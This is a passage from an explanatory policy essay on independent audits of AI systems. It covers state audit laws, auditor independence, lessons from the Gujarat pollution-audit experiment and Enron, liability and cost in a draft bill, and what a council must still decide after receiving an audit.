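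Some states have moved faster. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California will set standards for verification organisations and keep a register of AI auditors, and only registered auditors will be allowed to sell AI audits there. Under its law, the state aims to have certified verifiers by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

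### Who should choose, pay and discipline the auditor?

An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client. The best evidence on how much this matters is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For one type of air pollution, those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%.

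For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether how auditors are chosen matters more than how they are paid or checked. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a safety assessment of a language model. But regulators could try the same arrangement with AI auditors, and having a second auditor repeat a random tenth of the tests would be fairly cheap.

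The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It criticizes the current arrangement, in which developers either test their own models or select the outsiders who do. The accord and the June draft would both let developers select their auditors, although the draft would require auditors to disclose their funding sources.

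Auditors themselves have asked for stricter rules. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls, for instance, may not judge them objectively. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent checks on auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, that rules would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

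Both executives have a commercial interest in accreditation rules, which would bring business to established firms. The rules could also keep out cheaper competitors, including university researchers and small non-profits that know more about AI models than most accountants do. Their criticism of the accord is still correct, because two companies could keep the same promise by buying audits of very different quality. A regulator could reduce the risk of protecting incumbents by testing applicants on systems with planted faults and licensing anyone who finds enough of them.

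It is also unclear who would punish a bad auditor. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body to inspect auditors and banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

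Under the June draft, the government could revoke the licence of an organisation whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. But the draft would give licensed organisations almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, not just carelessness. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would address that fear and still give auditors a financial reason to be careful.

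### The industry's case on cost and secrecy

Audits of advanced models can be expensive. The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, and Stan reports that OpenAI paid for them. Salaries would add to this. If a regular audit used the same amount, two a year would cost $800,000 in tokens. That is 0.16% of revenue for a company at the draft bill's threshold of $500 million, and 40% for a start-up with revenue of $2 million. Desai agrees that an audit too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market, and wants the requirements to reflect the risk.

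Cost is therefore a good reason to exempt small developers of low-risk systems, but a weak reason to exempt the largest companies. OpenAI supports required audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But a large company may support rules because they cost its smaller rivals relatively more, so its support doesn't show that the rules are well designed.

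The secrecy objection is more serious. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put companies' trade secrets and private records at risk. An audit firm that works for several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves.

The June draft tries to address this by letting developers impose reasonable security rules on auditors, as long as the rules are narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential information. It would also exempt audit reports from freedom of information requests. This protects companies, but a hospital or city council choosing a model might never see the audit. A public summary could state what the auditor tested, what the company refused to show and which serious faults remained, without revealing how the model works.

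### What the overseer still has to decide

Suppose the council receives a competent and honest audit of its hardship-grant system, and the audit concludes that the system "performs as intended". The council still can't just file the report and carry on.

**Did the auditor examine the right things?** The auditor may have tested only applications written in English, or only the software and not the staff who use it. The council should compare the audit's scope with the complaints it receives and the people it serves, and ask what the auditor requested but didn't get. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could miss the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. A councillor who has spent years helping people claim benefits may be better than the auditor at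 spotting what is missing.

**Is the remaining risk acceptable?** Suppose the audit finds that the system wrongly rejects 20 of every 400 people entitled to a grant, down from 30 under the old manual process, but that the number of disabled people among those rejected has doubled from six to 12. An auditor can measure this and a lawyer can advise on whether it is lawful, but the council has to decide whether to accept it and answer to voters for that decision.

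The June draft blurs this division of work. Protection against catastrophic risk is acceptable under the draft if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, and the auditor assesses whether the developer has met this standard. A private firm chosen by the developer would then judge how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. Legislators, or a regulator answerable to them, could instead set the limit and leave the auditor to check whether the model stays within it.

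**When should the system be audited again?** The council's approval should state the date of the next audit, the events that would bring it forward, and the person at the provider who must report those events. The council should also decide now what happens if that audit doesn't arrive. An approval that lapses automatically gives the provider a reason to book the auditor in time. Otherwise, the council may still be relying on the same report in five years.
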